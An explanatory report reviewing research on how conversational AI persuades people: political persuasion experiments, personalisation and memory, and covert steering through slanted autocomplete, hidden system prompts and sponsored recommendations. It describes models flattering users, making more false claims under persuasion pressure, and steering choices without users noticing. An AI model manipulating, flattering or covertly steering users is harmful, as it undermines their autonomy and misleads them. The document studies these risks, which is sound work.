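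Replika did not answer Nature's questions for an article carried by Scientific American, but in 2023 the company said it had fine-tuned its models to respond more safely. The article also describes many contented users, some of whom preferred Replika to their friends because it listened without judging them. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants said his companion's understanding of his autism was worth the $40 he paid. De Freitas told Boles that attachment to an AI is not in itself a problem and can make people more resilient. These benefits are a good reason to offer companions, but they do not depend on making users feel guilty for leaving.

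The apps also lose most people who try them without having sought a companion. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, 22% of those who used Replika for three weeks said a month later that they had kept using it after the study, compared with 62% of those who played word games. Someone who stops after three weeks would pay for a month at most, so a subscription business depends on the minority who stay.

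## How far can talking to an AI change beliefs and actions?

An assistant that someone talks to every day has many chances to influence what they think. The best evidence on the effect of a single conversation comes from politics, where researchers have instructed models to argue for a position and measured how much people's views changed.

### How a persuasion experiment works

Researchers ask people how strongly they agree with a statement, on a scale from 0 to 100. They then randomly assign some to talk to a model that argues for the statement, and the rest to a control group that has no such conversation. Afterwards they ask everyone again. The persuasion effect is the difference between the two groups' average final answers. The control group matters because people sometimes change their answers just from thinking about a question twice.

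If the control group averages 45 out of 100 and the persuaded group averages 55, the effect is 10 percentage points, but that does not mean 10% of people changed sides. If everyone moved from 45 to 55, they all went from mild opposition to mild support, but if everyone moved from 15 to 25, nobody changed sides. Other studies measure the share of people who support a policy or sign a petition. In those studies, a 10-point effect does mean ten more people in every hundred, so the two kinds of figure are not comparable.

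### What makes a model persuasive?

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, Science, December 2025), the largest study so far, tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults across 707 political issues. Conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. They moved people by 9.4 points, or by 15.2 points among those who initially disagreed with the model's position.

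The researchers also estimated how much each of several changes added to the effect.

| Change | Effect without it (points) | Points added |
|---|---|---|
| Talking with GPT-4.5 instead of reading 200 words it wrote | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 8.6 | 3.5 |
| Having a reward model choose each reply (open models) | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| Instructing the model to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
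| Training a model with ten times the computing power (projected) | 10.6 | 1.6 |
| Giving the model information about the user | 8.5 | 0.4 |

Larger models were more persuasive when the researchers gave them all the same post-training, but size made no reliable difference among models that companies had each post-trained differently. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or Grok-3 (9.1), which are both probably much larger.

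That version of GPT-4o was probably GG, the sycophantic update that OpenAI returned to in April 2025, but flattery may not be why it was persuasive. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken conversations, found that sycophancy affected how people experienced a conversation but not whether they changed their opinion. The AI was sycophantic in nearly all of those conversations, though, which makes the effect of sycophancy hard to isolate.

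Studies also disagree on whether conversation persuades better than text. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Hackenburg and colleagues had a much larger sample, so their estimate is better, at least for conversations of this length.

### Small models can catch up

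The result most relevant to a capability plateau concerns Llama-3.1-8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop. Training GPT-4o took roughly fifty times as much computing power. Hackenburg and colleagues collected 56,283 persuasive conversations and used them to train a reward model to predict how much a reply would change a person's mind. At each turn, the small model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the reward model chose the one it scored as most persuasive.

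According to a 2025 preprint by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, this method raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Across the small and large open models, it added 2.3 points on average. On the researchers' curve for model size, each tenfold increase in computing power adds 1.6 points, so the average gain is equivalent to using about 27 times as much computing power (10^(2.3/1.6) ≈ 27).

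Kobi Hackenburg said in the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) that "very small, widely-available models" can become as persuasive as massive proprietary ones. The experiment supports a slightly weaker claim, because the small model could write persuasive replies but needed a large reward model, a version of GPT-4o, to pick them out. When the researchers instead trained the small and large open models to imitate 9,000 successful conversations, they found no significant gain in persuasiveness.

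Direct training worked better in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026), in which 835 people read political texts. An 8-billion-parameter model changed attitudes more after training on persuasive arguments than before it (d = 0.30), but further training on preferences between arguments added nothing. The two studies' results conflict on which kind of training works. GPT-4's texts did no better than neutral ones in this experiment, so short texts may have been a weak test of any model's persuasiveness.

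Choosing replies with a reward model added only 0.6 points for the companies' own models, which were already more persuasive. The method seems to help less persuasive models more than it helps strong ones. If capabilities stopped improving, the most persuasive systems might not get much better, but many more people could build systems nearly as good.

### Voters in three countries

Preferences between candidates might be harder to change than views on policy, because many people have no firm view on a given policy. Lin and colleagues tested this before three elections, in a study published in Nature in December 2025. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes the American experiment, in which more than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that supported Kamala Harris or Donald Trump.

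The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, according to Waldron (2026) in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, about four times the effect of the advertisements that researchers tested in 2016 and 2020. The pro-Trump model had less effect on likely Harris voters. Waldron reports a shift of 1.5 points, while Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads* reports 2.3.

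In experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, opposition voters moved by about 10 points. The effect was also at least 10 points for a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. It may have been smaller in the presidential race because Americans already knew a great deal about Trump and Harris. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research showing that voters are easier to persuade about candidates they know less about.

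About a third of the American effect remained a month later. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month.

### Why do facts persuade, and are they true?

In Canada and Poland, Lin and colleagues also stopped some models from citing facts. The persuasive effect fell by more than half in Canada and by 78% in Poland, enough to reduce a 10-point shift to about 2 points.

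Hackenburg and colleagues found the same pattern on policy issues. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Simply telling the model to be persuasive worked better than having it draw out the listener's views first or appeal to their moral values, two techniques that human campaigners use. These techniques may still work better when people use them, since a listener may doubt that a program cares about their views.

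Instructing a model to use facts does not always make it more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, gave four newer models the exact instructions that Hackenburg and colleagues had used. The instructions made little difference on average, but they reduced GPT-4.1's effect on the share of people who took the model's side from 17.1 points to 12.7. Some newer models may already use as many facts as a listener can absorb, but that would not explain why GPT-4.1 became less persuasive.

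The models' factual claims also became less accurate as the models became more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims using a model with web search, whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. It rated 81% of the claims accurate overall. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, it rated 62% of claims accurate when the researchers had told GPT-4o to use facts, and 78% when they had given it other instructions.

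They also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training. The effect rose from 9.4 points to 15.9, or to about 26 among people who had disagreed at the start. The number of claims per conversation rose from 5.6 to 22.5, and the inaccurate share rose from 16% to 30%. A person would therefore encounter about seven inaccurate claims in a nine-minute conversation, instead of about one.

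The false claims do not seem to make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one large model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, a senior researcher on both studies, suspects that a model under pressure to supply more and more facts runs out of true ones. If so, better fact-checking might remove many of the falsehoods without making the model much less persuasive. But a company or campaign that measured only persuasion would have no reason to pay for fact-checking, and listeners would rarely notice the errors.

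Better models do not necessarily make fewer false claims. GPT-4.5 made more than GPT-3.5, which came out over two years earlier. In Lin and colleagues' study, models that supported right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, even though the researchers had told every model to stick to facts.

### Persuading people of the truth

The same method can correct false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had people describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against their reasons. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction was still there two months later.

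Waldron reports that Pennycook, Rand and colleagues have since found that AI arguments reduce belief in conspiracy theories even when people think they are talking to a human expert. This suggests that the arguments themselves persuade people, rather than any special trust in machines. It also supports the original finding, though a replication by an unconnected group would be stronger evidence.

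The effect lasted better than the political ones, perhaps because the model answered each person's own reasons, or because conspiracy believers rarely hear detailed replies to them. The model's side was also easier to argue, since there is plenty of accurate evidence against most conspiracy theories and so there was less need to invent any. A model told to defend an assigned position will not always have that much accurate evidence to use.

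### Are chatbots better than campaign advertisements?

Chen and colleagues compared models with real campaign material. In August 2025 they assigned 12,988 Americans to talk to one of four models, watch a political advertisement or do neither. They then measured the share who supported the position.

| Position | Effect of the models (points) | Effect of an advertisement (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition | 20.3 | 13.5 |
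| The minimum wage should not rise to $15 an hour | 13.6 | 5.9 |

Claude Sonnet 4 was the most persuasive model on both subjects. An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers had found no significant difference between an AI and campaign material. They attribute the change to more capable models.

Some of the conversations' advantage over the advertisements could come from giving people more material. People watched a video for 30 to 60 seconds, whereas the typical conversation had seven turns and about 600 words from the model. Because of a technical fault, nobody saw the minimum-wage advertisement, so its figure is an estimate from the earlier experiment, adjusted for differences between the participants. The result is still useful to a campaign choosing whether to pay for videos or conversations.

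AI is still more persuasive than people, even experts, when both hold conversations, according to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). This comparison removes the difference in format between them.

### From opinions to actions

Changing an answer on an opinion scale takes no effort. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) therefore asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions, on subjects including nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, and agreed to receive messages from the organisation. The control group talked to an AI about something neutral.

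A persuasive conversation raised the share of people who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. It also made people 6 to 11 points more likely to donate to the organisation behind the petition instead of another charity. In the first experiment, people gave that organisation 8p more on average. These are real actions, but they took little effort or money, and the study does not show that a chatbot could persuade someone to refuse a vaccine or leave a job.

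The strategies that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most signatures. Telling the model to focus on facts about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes in the second experiment, but it raised the signing rate by 16.2 points, the least of eight strategies. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and letting the model combine all the strategies raised it by 23.7.

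Across the eight strategies, the correlation between the effect on attitudes and the effect on signing was 0.18, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, it was 0.05. Neither differed significantly from zero. With so few data points, the experiments could have missed a fairly strong correlation, and the strategies differed so little in their effect on signing that one would have been hard to detect. Still, the results are good reason not to assume that the chatbot that shifts opinion most will also change behaviour most.

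The difference may depend on who responds. Attitudes changed mostly among people who had not already supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who had already supported it. An assistant can therefore affect what someone does without changing their mind. A person who is already inclined to send an angry message or stop seeing a relative may need only encouragement, which a flattering assistant gives. Nobody has tested whether the petition results extend to private decisions like these.

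### From paid participants to everyday life

Participants in all these experiments were paid. In the study of 707 issues, they could have stopped after two turns without losing money, but they stayed for seven on average. That suggests they found the conversations interesting, though people who join paid surveys have already set aside the time. Hackenburg and colleagues regard attention as perhaps the most important limit on AI persuasion outside the laboratory.

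A message's effect on average opinion depends on how many people pay attention to it, as well as how far it moves each of them. In a hypothetical city of 100,000 voters, a campaign's chatbot moves the 500 people who talk to it by 10 points each, which moves average opinion in the city by 0.05 points. A television advertisement moves its 60,000 viewers by only half a point each, but this moves the average by 0.3 points, six times as much as the chatbot.

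A personal assistant already has its users' attention. If a quarter of the city's voters used one daily, as a quarter of American adults do, and it moved each of them by one point, average opinion would move by 0.25 points, nearly as much as with the advertisement. But someone would first have to instruct the assistant to argue for one side. In the experiments, researchers told the models to persuade, whereas an ordinary assistant has no such instruction and is mostly used for tasks such as recipes and spreadsheets. *The AI's Poker Face* points out that it is still unclear how much an assistant influences beliefs during these tasks.

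Competing messages would also weaken the effect. Vargiu and Nai note that real voters hear many rival arguments and can ignore any source they like. In the experiments, people heard only one side and answered the questions immediately afterwards. During a campaign, the other party's replies would cancel out some of the change in opinion. Competing messages protect people less when they ask an assistant about a subject nobody else is discussing with them, such as whether a supplement works.

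One difference may make the experiments understate everyday influence. Lin and colleagues' participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent makes it less persuasive. The net effect of all these differences is unknown, so although a 10-point shift in an experiment is evidence of what a conversation can do, it doesn't predict how assistants will affect public opinion.

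### What happens after the tenth conversation?

There is little research on repeated persuasion. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that most studies used a single, simplified encounter, such as rating one message. These studies cannot show whether people get used to a model's arguments or become steadily more convinced.

The month-long follow-ups do not settle this either, because a single measurement after one month can't show whether the remaining effect will last or keep fading. Suppose a conversation moves someone by 10 points, 4 of those points remain a month later, and the person has a similar conversation every month. If each conversation's effect keeps fading at the same rate, the total shift immediately after each one will be 10 points, then 14, then 15.6, and will level off just below 17. If the remaining 4 points never fade, 12 conversations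 will leave a lasting shift of 48 points.

Both calculations assume that the twelfth conversation works as well as the first, which is unlikely. The model would start to repeat its arguments, and people who were easy to persuade would already have changed their minds. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite theories that human psychology firmly limits how far people can be persuaded. But people may come to trust a familiar assistant more, which could make later conversations more persuasive.

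In *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026), 770 Italian adults discussed climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation with the same model once a week for four weeks. After each conversation, they reported how far their views had changed and how firmly they held their original arguments. The researchers have published the conversations for others to analyse.

The data have some weaknesses as a test of persuasion. Fewer than a third of the 2,644 people who registered completed the study and passed its quality checks, and those who stayed may have been unusually interested or patient. The website encouraged participants to challenge the model, and the researchers told the model to point out fallacies in their arguments, which is nearly the opposite of how a flattering assistant behaves. The study also had no control group. A better test would randomly assign people to assistants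 that did or did not favour one side of an issue, and follow them for a year.

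## Does knowing the user make an assistant more influential?

In most persuasion experiments, the model has no prior information about the participant, whereas a personal assistant may have years of its user's conversations to draw on. The evidence on whether information about the user makes a model more persuasive is mixed, partly because researchers use "personalisation" for several different techniques.

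### Profile, memory and training

Personalisation means adapting replies to a particular user. An assistant can do this using a profile, which is a short description of the user, or memory of past chats. A developer can also train the assistant on that user's reactions.

Suppose the retired novelist asks whether to pay £2,000 to self-publish his book. An assistant with no information about him lists the costs and typical sales. One with a profile showing that he lives on a pension warns that £2,000 is a lot to lose and suggests a small print run. One with memory has a record that two agents turned the book down in the spring and that he wanted copies for his grandchildren. If he usually gives encouragement a thumbs-up, an assistant trained on his reactions may tell him only that the book deserves readers and that he should go ahead.

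Profiles and memories are usually text that the model reads before it replies, so a company can let users see and delete them. Training changes the model, or the reward model that selects its replies, and those changes are harder to inspect.

### Advertisements that match a personality

Some of the evidence for a large effect comes from advertising. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT write messages for people with particular personalities or moral outlooks, such as an iPhone advertisement for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic". In 20 of 33 tests, across seven studies with 1,788 people, a message worked significantly better on people it matched.

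Most of those tests compared messages written for different kinds of people. An introvert's dislike of an advertisement written for extraverts would count as evidence for personalisation, even if a generic advertisement would have worked as well as one written for introverts. The final study avoided this problem by comparing tailored advertisements with generic ones. People who first saw a tailored advertisement for a weekend in Rome said they would pay $117 more for the trip than people who first saw a generic one. There was no significant difference for Nike sneakers, and participants did not buy anything in the study.

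Each advertisement in that study used only one personality trait. When given several traits, ChatGPT wrote a sentence for each instead of combining them. Newer models may well do better, but a longer description of someone doesn't necessarily make a message more persuasive.

### What does the 81.2% figure compare?

The best-known figure comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), in which 900 Americans debated subjects such as school uniforms for about ten minutes, against either GPT-4 or another person. In half the debates, one side received six facts about its opponent: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that people would agree more with their opponent after the debate were 81.2% higher.

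The 81.2% figure compares GPT-4, which had personal facts, with human debaters who had none, so it includes any advantage GPT-4 has over people in general. Without the facts, GPT-4 raised the odds by 21.9%, which could have been chance. Dividing the first result by the second gives the contribution of the facts, 1.812 / 1.219 ≈ 1.49, or about 49% higher odds.

Suppose 30% of people reach a certain level of agreement after debating another person. On these estimates, about 34% would reach it after debating ordinary GPT-4, and about 44% after debating GPT-4 that had the personal facts.

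The original paper reported a statistically significant difference between the two versions of GPT-4. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues withdrew that claim in *Author Correction* (September 2026) because of a calculation error. The corrected 95% confidence interval runs from 2.9% lower odds to 127.6% higher odds (P = 0.07). The experiment therefore suggests a benefit from personal facts but can't rule out that there is none. Human debaters who received the same facts did no better than those who didn't.

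Later papers don't always make the comparison clear. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* attributes the 81.2% to GPT-4 "given access to personal information" without mentioning that the baseline was human debaters, so a reader could easily mistake the figure for the effect of that information. An earlier version of the study with 820 people, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), reported a nearly identical 81.7% against the same human baseline.

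### Why do the large political experiments find so little?

Hackenburg and colleagues tested three ways of personalising a conversation in their study of 707 political issues. They told the model what the person thought about the issue and why, trained models on conversations that included such information, and trained a reward model to choose replies using it. The two kinds of training also used nine demographic and political facts about the person. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points on a 100-point scale (confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), compared with the 9.4 points that a whole conversation moved people. No method added more than one point.

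Smaller political studies have found no benefit from tailoring messages to the reader. Argyle and colleagues found no evidence that tailored messages worked better than a single generic one. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, GPT-4 wrote messages based on people's demographics and was told to keep them from noticing the tailoring. These messages also did no better than generic ones. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) say this result may be a lower bound, since they tested only one model and one way of prompting it.

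A missing comparison group can make personalisation look more powerful than it is. In three of Lin and colleagues' election experiments, personalisation appeared to be the most effective strategy when the researchers analysed the conversations afterwards. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) reports that a fourth experiment included people who received unpersonalised answers, and the difference was not significant. The experiment on conspiracy beliefs has a similar limitation, because every persuasive conversation in it was personalised.

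These results conflict less than the headline figures suggest. Salvi and colleagues' interval is wide enough to include an effect as small as the one in the much larger study. The subject probably matters too. An assistant can promote a trip to Rome by describing museums to one person and nightclubs to another, whereas the strongest evidence about a tax policy may be the same for everyone. In *Tailored Truths* (2025), personalised arguments alone did worse than simple ones, but they did better when the model combined them with invented statistics.

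*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, argues that personalisation gives a system more options, so the useful question is which kind works and by how much. A system that used personal information perfectly could never do worse than one without it, because it could ignore anything unhelpful. But real systems make mistakes, and in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), donation appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person raised less than generic ones. An assistant with an outdated memory could lose influence in the same way.

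### Five days of relationship advice

Political experiments measure a single conversation with a model that promotes an opinion. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google DeepMind researchers, is closer to ordinary use. In it, 992 people talked with an AI about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days, on topics such as setting boundaries and showing appreciation.

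Each person used one of three randomly assigned versions of the assistant. One kept no information between sessions, another received a growing summary of earlier conversations, and the third received a description that Gemini had written from a long questionnaire about the person's life, personality and habits. People clearly noticed the personalisation in both versions that had it.

Before the study began, the researchers registered five main questions and how they would analyse them. They corrected for the number of tests only in the results for those questions, so some of the exploratory results may be chance findings.

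| Outcome | Planned or exploratory | Memory, compared with none | Survey, compared with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the AI | Planned | No detectable difference | No detectable difference |
| Impossible suggestions accepted | Planned | No detectable difference | No detectable difference |
| Self-reported disclosure | Planned | No detectable difference | No detectable difference |
| Comfort asking chatbots for advice | Planned | No detectable difference | No detectable difference |
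| Regret about sharing or decisions | Planned | No detectable difference | No detectable difference |
| Comfort asking experts for advice | Planned | No detectable difference | Higher |
| Advice uptake after the first session | Exploratory | 0.34 points lower | 0.39 points lower |
| Personal details counted in messages | Exploratory | Rose faster | No clear difference |
| Plausible suggestions accepted | Exploratory | 0.48 more | No detectable difference |

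Talking to the AI repeatedly affected closeness more than what the AI knew about the user. Closeness grew by about 0.15 points per session in every group, while its average over the study was 4.16 without personalisation, 4.18 with memory and 4.22 with the survey.

The lower uptake of advice on the first day is hard to interpret. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may find it intrusive when an AI they have just met seems to know them. But uptake was nearly as low in the memory group, before the assistant had anything to remember. That group's assistant already had instructions on how to personalise, so the wording of those instructions may explain the lower uptake in both groups. Uptake then rose in every group, and fastest in the survey group, where the gap had roughly halved by the fifth day.

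The increase in disclosure is more relevant to a personal assistant. Across the whole study, the count of personal details averaged 3.34 with memory and 3.04 without, a difference that narrowly missed significance after correction. The memory group did not report deeper or more intimate conversations. If the finding holds up, memory could create a feedback loop in which people tell an assistant more because it remembers, which gives it more to remember.

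The study could still have missed modest effects, because the researchers designed it to detect differences of about 0.3 standard deviations. From their figures, the 95% confidence interval for the survey group's extra closeness runs from about −0.2 to +0.3 points. The upper end would be a small effect, equivalent to two more days of talking to the AI.

A longer trial by Kirk and colleagues, which studied relationship-seeking AI over a month, found a slightly different pattern. Akbulut and colleagues note that the trial also varied whether the AI could see earlier chats. This access did not affect how appealing people found the AI or how healthy they were at the end. It did lead them to see the AI more as a friend than a tool, and it made them more inclined to think AI systems are conscious.

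### When do personal details change a decision?

Two experiments in 2026 tailored an assistant's explanations to the user and got nearly opposite results. In Rahman, Cowan and Desai's *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), 240 American investors ranked three drug companies, discussed them with GPT-5.4 and ranked them again. The assistant always argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned in advance. Some versions tied the argument to the investor's job, age, income or values, and some matched the assistant's way of speaking to the investor's personality.

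When the assistant tailored its argument to the person, 59.2% of people changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% without tailoring, and rankings moved about 50% further towards the assistant's choice. Matching the person's style had no reliable effect. Tailoring also didn't change how likely people said they were to invest in each company, so it may mainly have changed close decisions.

An adviser can reasonably consider a client's income, but this assistant had to defend its assigned ranking whatever the user's income was. The same salary could be used to support any of the six possible rankings, so the personal details made the advice more convincing but no more suitable. This matters in practice because, as Rahman and colleagues note, ChatGPT began letting users connect their financial accounts in June 2026.

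Yazan and colleagues asked 407 people in Britain to judge a flood-protection budget for an invented city. Experts recommended the budget, and an assistant then argued that they had exaggerated the risks. Some versions explained the arguments through the person's work, studies or hobbies, and some added praise and emojis. The plain, neutral version reduced confidence in the experts the most. Tailoring or warmth alone made the assistant about 7 points less persuasive on a 100-point scale, while using both made it roughly as persuasive as the plain version. Depending on the version, 54% to 60% of the people who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation.

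One likely reason for the difference is that age and income are relevant to an investment, while a hobby is irrelevant to whether a city needs flood barriers. Yazan and colleagues suggest that the extra analogies diluted the arguments. If relevance explains the difference, an assistant's knowledge of the user will matter most for questions about money, health and family, which people most often take to someone who knows them. This is still a hypothesis, since the two studies also differed in many other ways.

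### Does memory make an assistant more sycophantic?

There are good reasons to expect memory to increase flattery. Assistants tend to praise writing more when the user is identified as its author, and the novelist's assistant has that fact in its memory, along with his opinions and the criticisms that upset him.

OpenAI has said that memory sometimes worsened sycophancy in ChatGPT, but this is only weak evidence that knowing the user makes an assistant more influential. Akbulut and colleagues did not vary sycophancy, though they warn that an assistant could tailor its advice to what it knows of a person's worldview, which would combine the effects of flattery and personalisation.

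Memory could also reduce flattery. If the novelist once said he wanted an honest reader, an assistant that remembers this has a reason to be frank when he wants praise. The effect therefore depends on what the system stores and how post-training taught the model to use it.

Training on individual preferences carries a clearer risk. Suppose half of users choose praise over frank criticism 75% of the time, and the other half choose criticism 75% of the time. A reward model trained on everyone's choices scores the two equally. One trained only on the choices of a user who prefers praise scores praise higher by ln(0.75 / 0.25) ≈ 1.1. With a β of 0.5 and two replies that start out equally likely, training raises the odds of praise to exp(1.1 / 0.5), or about 9 to 1. That user gets praise 90% of the time, while a user who prefers criticism gets praise 10% of the time.

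Both users would probably be pleased. Akbulut and colleagues cite a 2026 study, *PRISM-X*, in which people preferred replies from models trained on user preference data to replies from models that only had personal information in their instructions. This result shows only what people choose now, and the user who loves praise may be the one who most needs criticism. A company could still easily take the result as proof that personal training serves people better.

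### What can the null results not exclude?

The most obvious gap is the amount of data. Salvi and colleagues' GPT-4 had six facts about each person, and Akbulut and colleagues' memory version had at most four earlier conversations. Years of chats with an assistant could reveal which arguments had changed a person's mind, and access to email and location could reveal that the person had just lost a job or was in a hospital. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that email, browsing history and calendars might have different effects. They also told their model to use only what people had stated, without guessing at anything else.

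Most of the models were not trained to exploit personal information. Hackenburg and colleagues' personalised reward model is a partial exception, and its small effect is the best evidence that such training would not make a large difference. But it learned from single conversations with many people, so it could not learn from one person's reactions over months, as a system trained on its own user could.

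A small average effect could also come from a large effect on a few people. If personalisation did nothing for 95% of participants, an average gain of 0.43 points would mean a gain of 8.6 points for the other 5%, almost as much as a whole conversation usually achieves. The study doesn't show that this happened, but it is worth checking because training on simulated users has produced models that manipulated only the small minority who rewarded manipulation.

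Finally, personalisation might increase influence by increasing use. An assistant that remembers its user saves time and is harder to replace, so people may consult it more often and about more things. Akbulut and colleagues fixed the number of sessions, so their study couldn't detect such an effect, even though repeated contact was what brought people closer to the AI. Someone who asks for advice twice as often could be influenced more overall even if each answer is no more persuasive.

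### An experiment that could settle it

A better test would recruit people who have used the same assistant for at least a year and agree to let it try to influence some low-stakes choices. For each choice, such as which of three charities should receive a donation, the assistant would argue for an option picked at random. The researchers would also randomly vary whether it could use no information about the user, a short profile, the last month of chats, or the user's whole file, including email. Some participants would have a model trained on which arguments had worked on them before.

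Detecting a rise from 50% to 55% in the share of people who follow the assistant would take about 1,600 people per group. Detecting a rise to 51% would take about 40,000 per group, which is feasible only for a company with very many users. Each person would need to make many choices under every condition so that researchers could distinguish a small effect on everyone from a large effect on a few. A second trial would switch memory on or off for a year and let people use the assistant as much as they liked.

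Assistants would become more persuasive every year, even if the underlying model did not improve, if their influence kept rising with the amount they stored about a user. If their influence levelled off after a short profile, limiting what they store would do little to reduce it, and how often people consult them would matter more.

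## Can an assistant steer users without their noticing?

In the political experiments, the models argued openly for one side. An assistant can also influence a choice without appearing to argue for anything, which is harder to notice. Even people who feel pushed may not know what the assistant is pushing them toward. Yun and colleagues' participants sometimes felt pushed when their companion kept pressing a subject, though its goals were hidden from them.

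### Five routes to one purchase

Suppose a woman asks her assistant which headphones to buy for her train commute. Pair A blocks more noise, pair B is more comfortable, and their batteries last equally long. She does not know that the assistant's developer earns a commission on B.

The assistant could select its facts, describing B's soft ear pads without mentioning that B lets in engine noise. It could list B first. It could suggest wording, offering to finish her "I mostly need" with "something comfortable" and then searching for that. It could make B the default by putting a pair in her basket, so she has to act to get anything else.

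The developer could also use the system prompt to tell the assistant to favour B whenever someone asks about headphones. The model would follow this hidden instruction through the other four routes, since it still has to write a reply. Every sentence she reads could be true, and B might even suit her.

### Writing with a slanted assistant

Suggested wording is the best-studied way an assistant might steer users without their noticing. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others had an assistant, based on the early model GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. A hidden prompt made the suggestions either positive or negative about social media. The researchers had to repeat this instruction just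 before each writer's latest sentence, because otherwise the suggestions drifted towards the views of strongly opinionated writers.

People who wrote with a slanted assistant were about twice as likely to argue its side as people who wrote alone. In a later survey, 45% of those whose assistant favoured social media said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. Each slant moved opinion by about 0.2 standard deviations, a small effect. Only 10% of people who already agreed with the assistant said its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed with it.

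Haste explains only part of the effect. The slant had more effect on the posts of people who wrote quickly, but it also changed the posts of people who spent four to six minutes writing five sentences.

Much the same team found the effect again in a study published in March 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Suggestions from GPT-3.5 moved their opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, more than reading the same arguments in a list did. Opinions moved even among the 30% or so who accepted no suggestions. That group was not random, but this probably does not exaggerate the effect, because people in the 2023 study accepted fewer suggestions when they disagreed with them.

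The second experiment recorded 1,097 people's opinions on subjects including the death penalty and fracking weeks before the writing task. Participants who wrote with GPT-4's slanted suggestions shifted towards the side the suggestions favoured, while the control group did not. The researchers warned some participants about the bias beforehand and told others immediately afterwards, but neither step reduced the shift. About three-quarters of those who had AI help called its suggestions reasonable and balanced, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

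A warning may fail here because it does not show people which of their thoughts the suggestions changed. Disclosure seems to work better against open argument, since *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* found that disclosure made a chatbot less persuasive. Nobody knows how long the writing effect lasts. An independent replication would make the effect more certain.

### A slanted adviser on a budget

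In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) tested whether a hidden slant also changes decisions. They asked 299 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans, to act as a mayor dividing money among four services. Participants made a budget, discussed it with GPT-3.5 and then decided again. Hidden text made the model liberal, conservative or neutral.

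Democrats who used the conservative version cut the share for education by 5.7 percentage points on average and raised the share for veterans' services by 5.5 points. Republicans who used the liberal version cut public safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5.0 points. All three versions used similar persuasion techniques, but the slanted ones emphasised different considerations, such as citizens' safety or a more equitable society. This difference in emphasis is close to the first route, selecting facts.

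About 54% of people given a slanted version of the assistant recognised the bias, and they were swayed no less than those who did not. That comparison included fewer than 200 people, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit from noticing the bias. Participants who said they knew more about AI than most people seemed slightly less affected on a few measures.

### Shopping with a sponsored chatbot

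The best evidence on purchases comes from *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026). In the study, 2,012 American e-book readers chose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500, using either a search page or a chatbot built on one of five leading models. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored.

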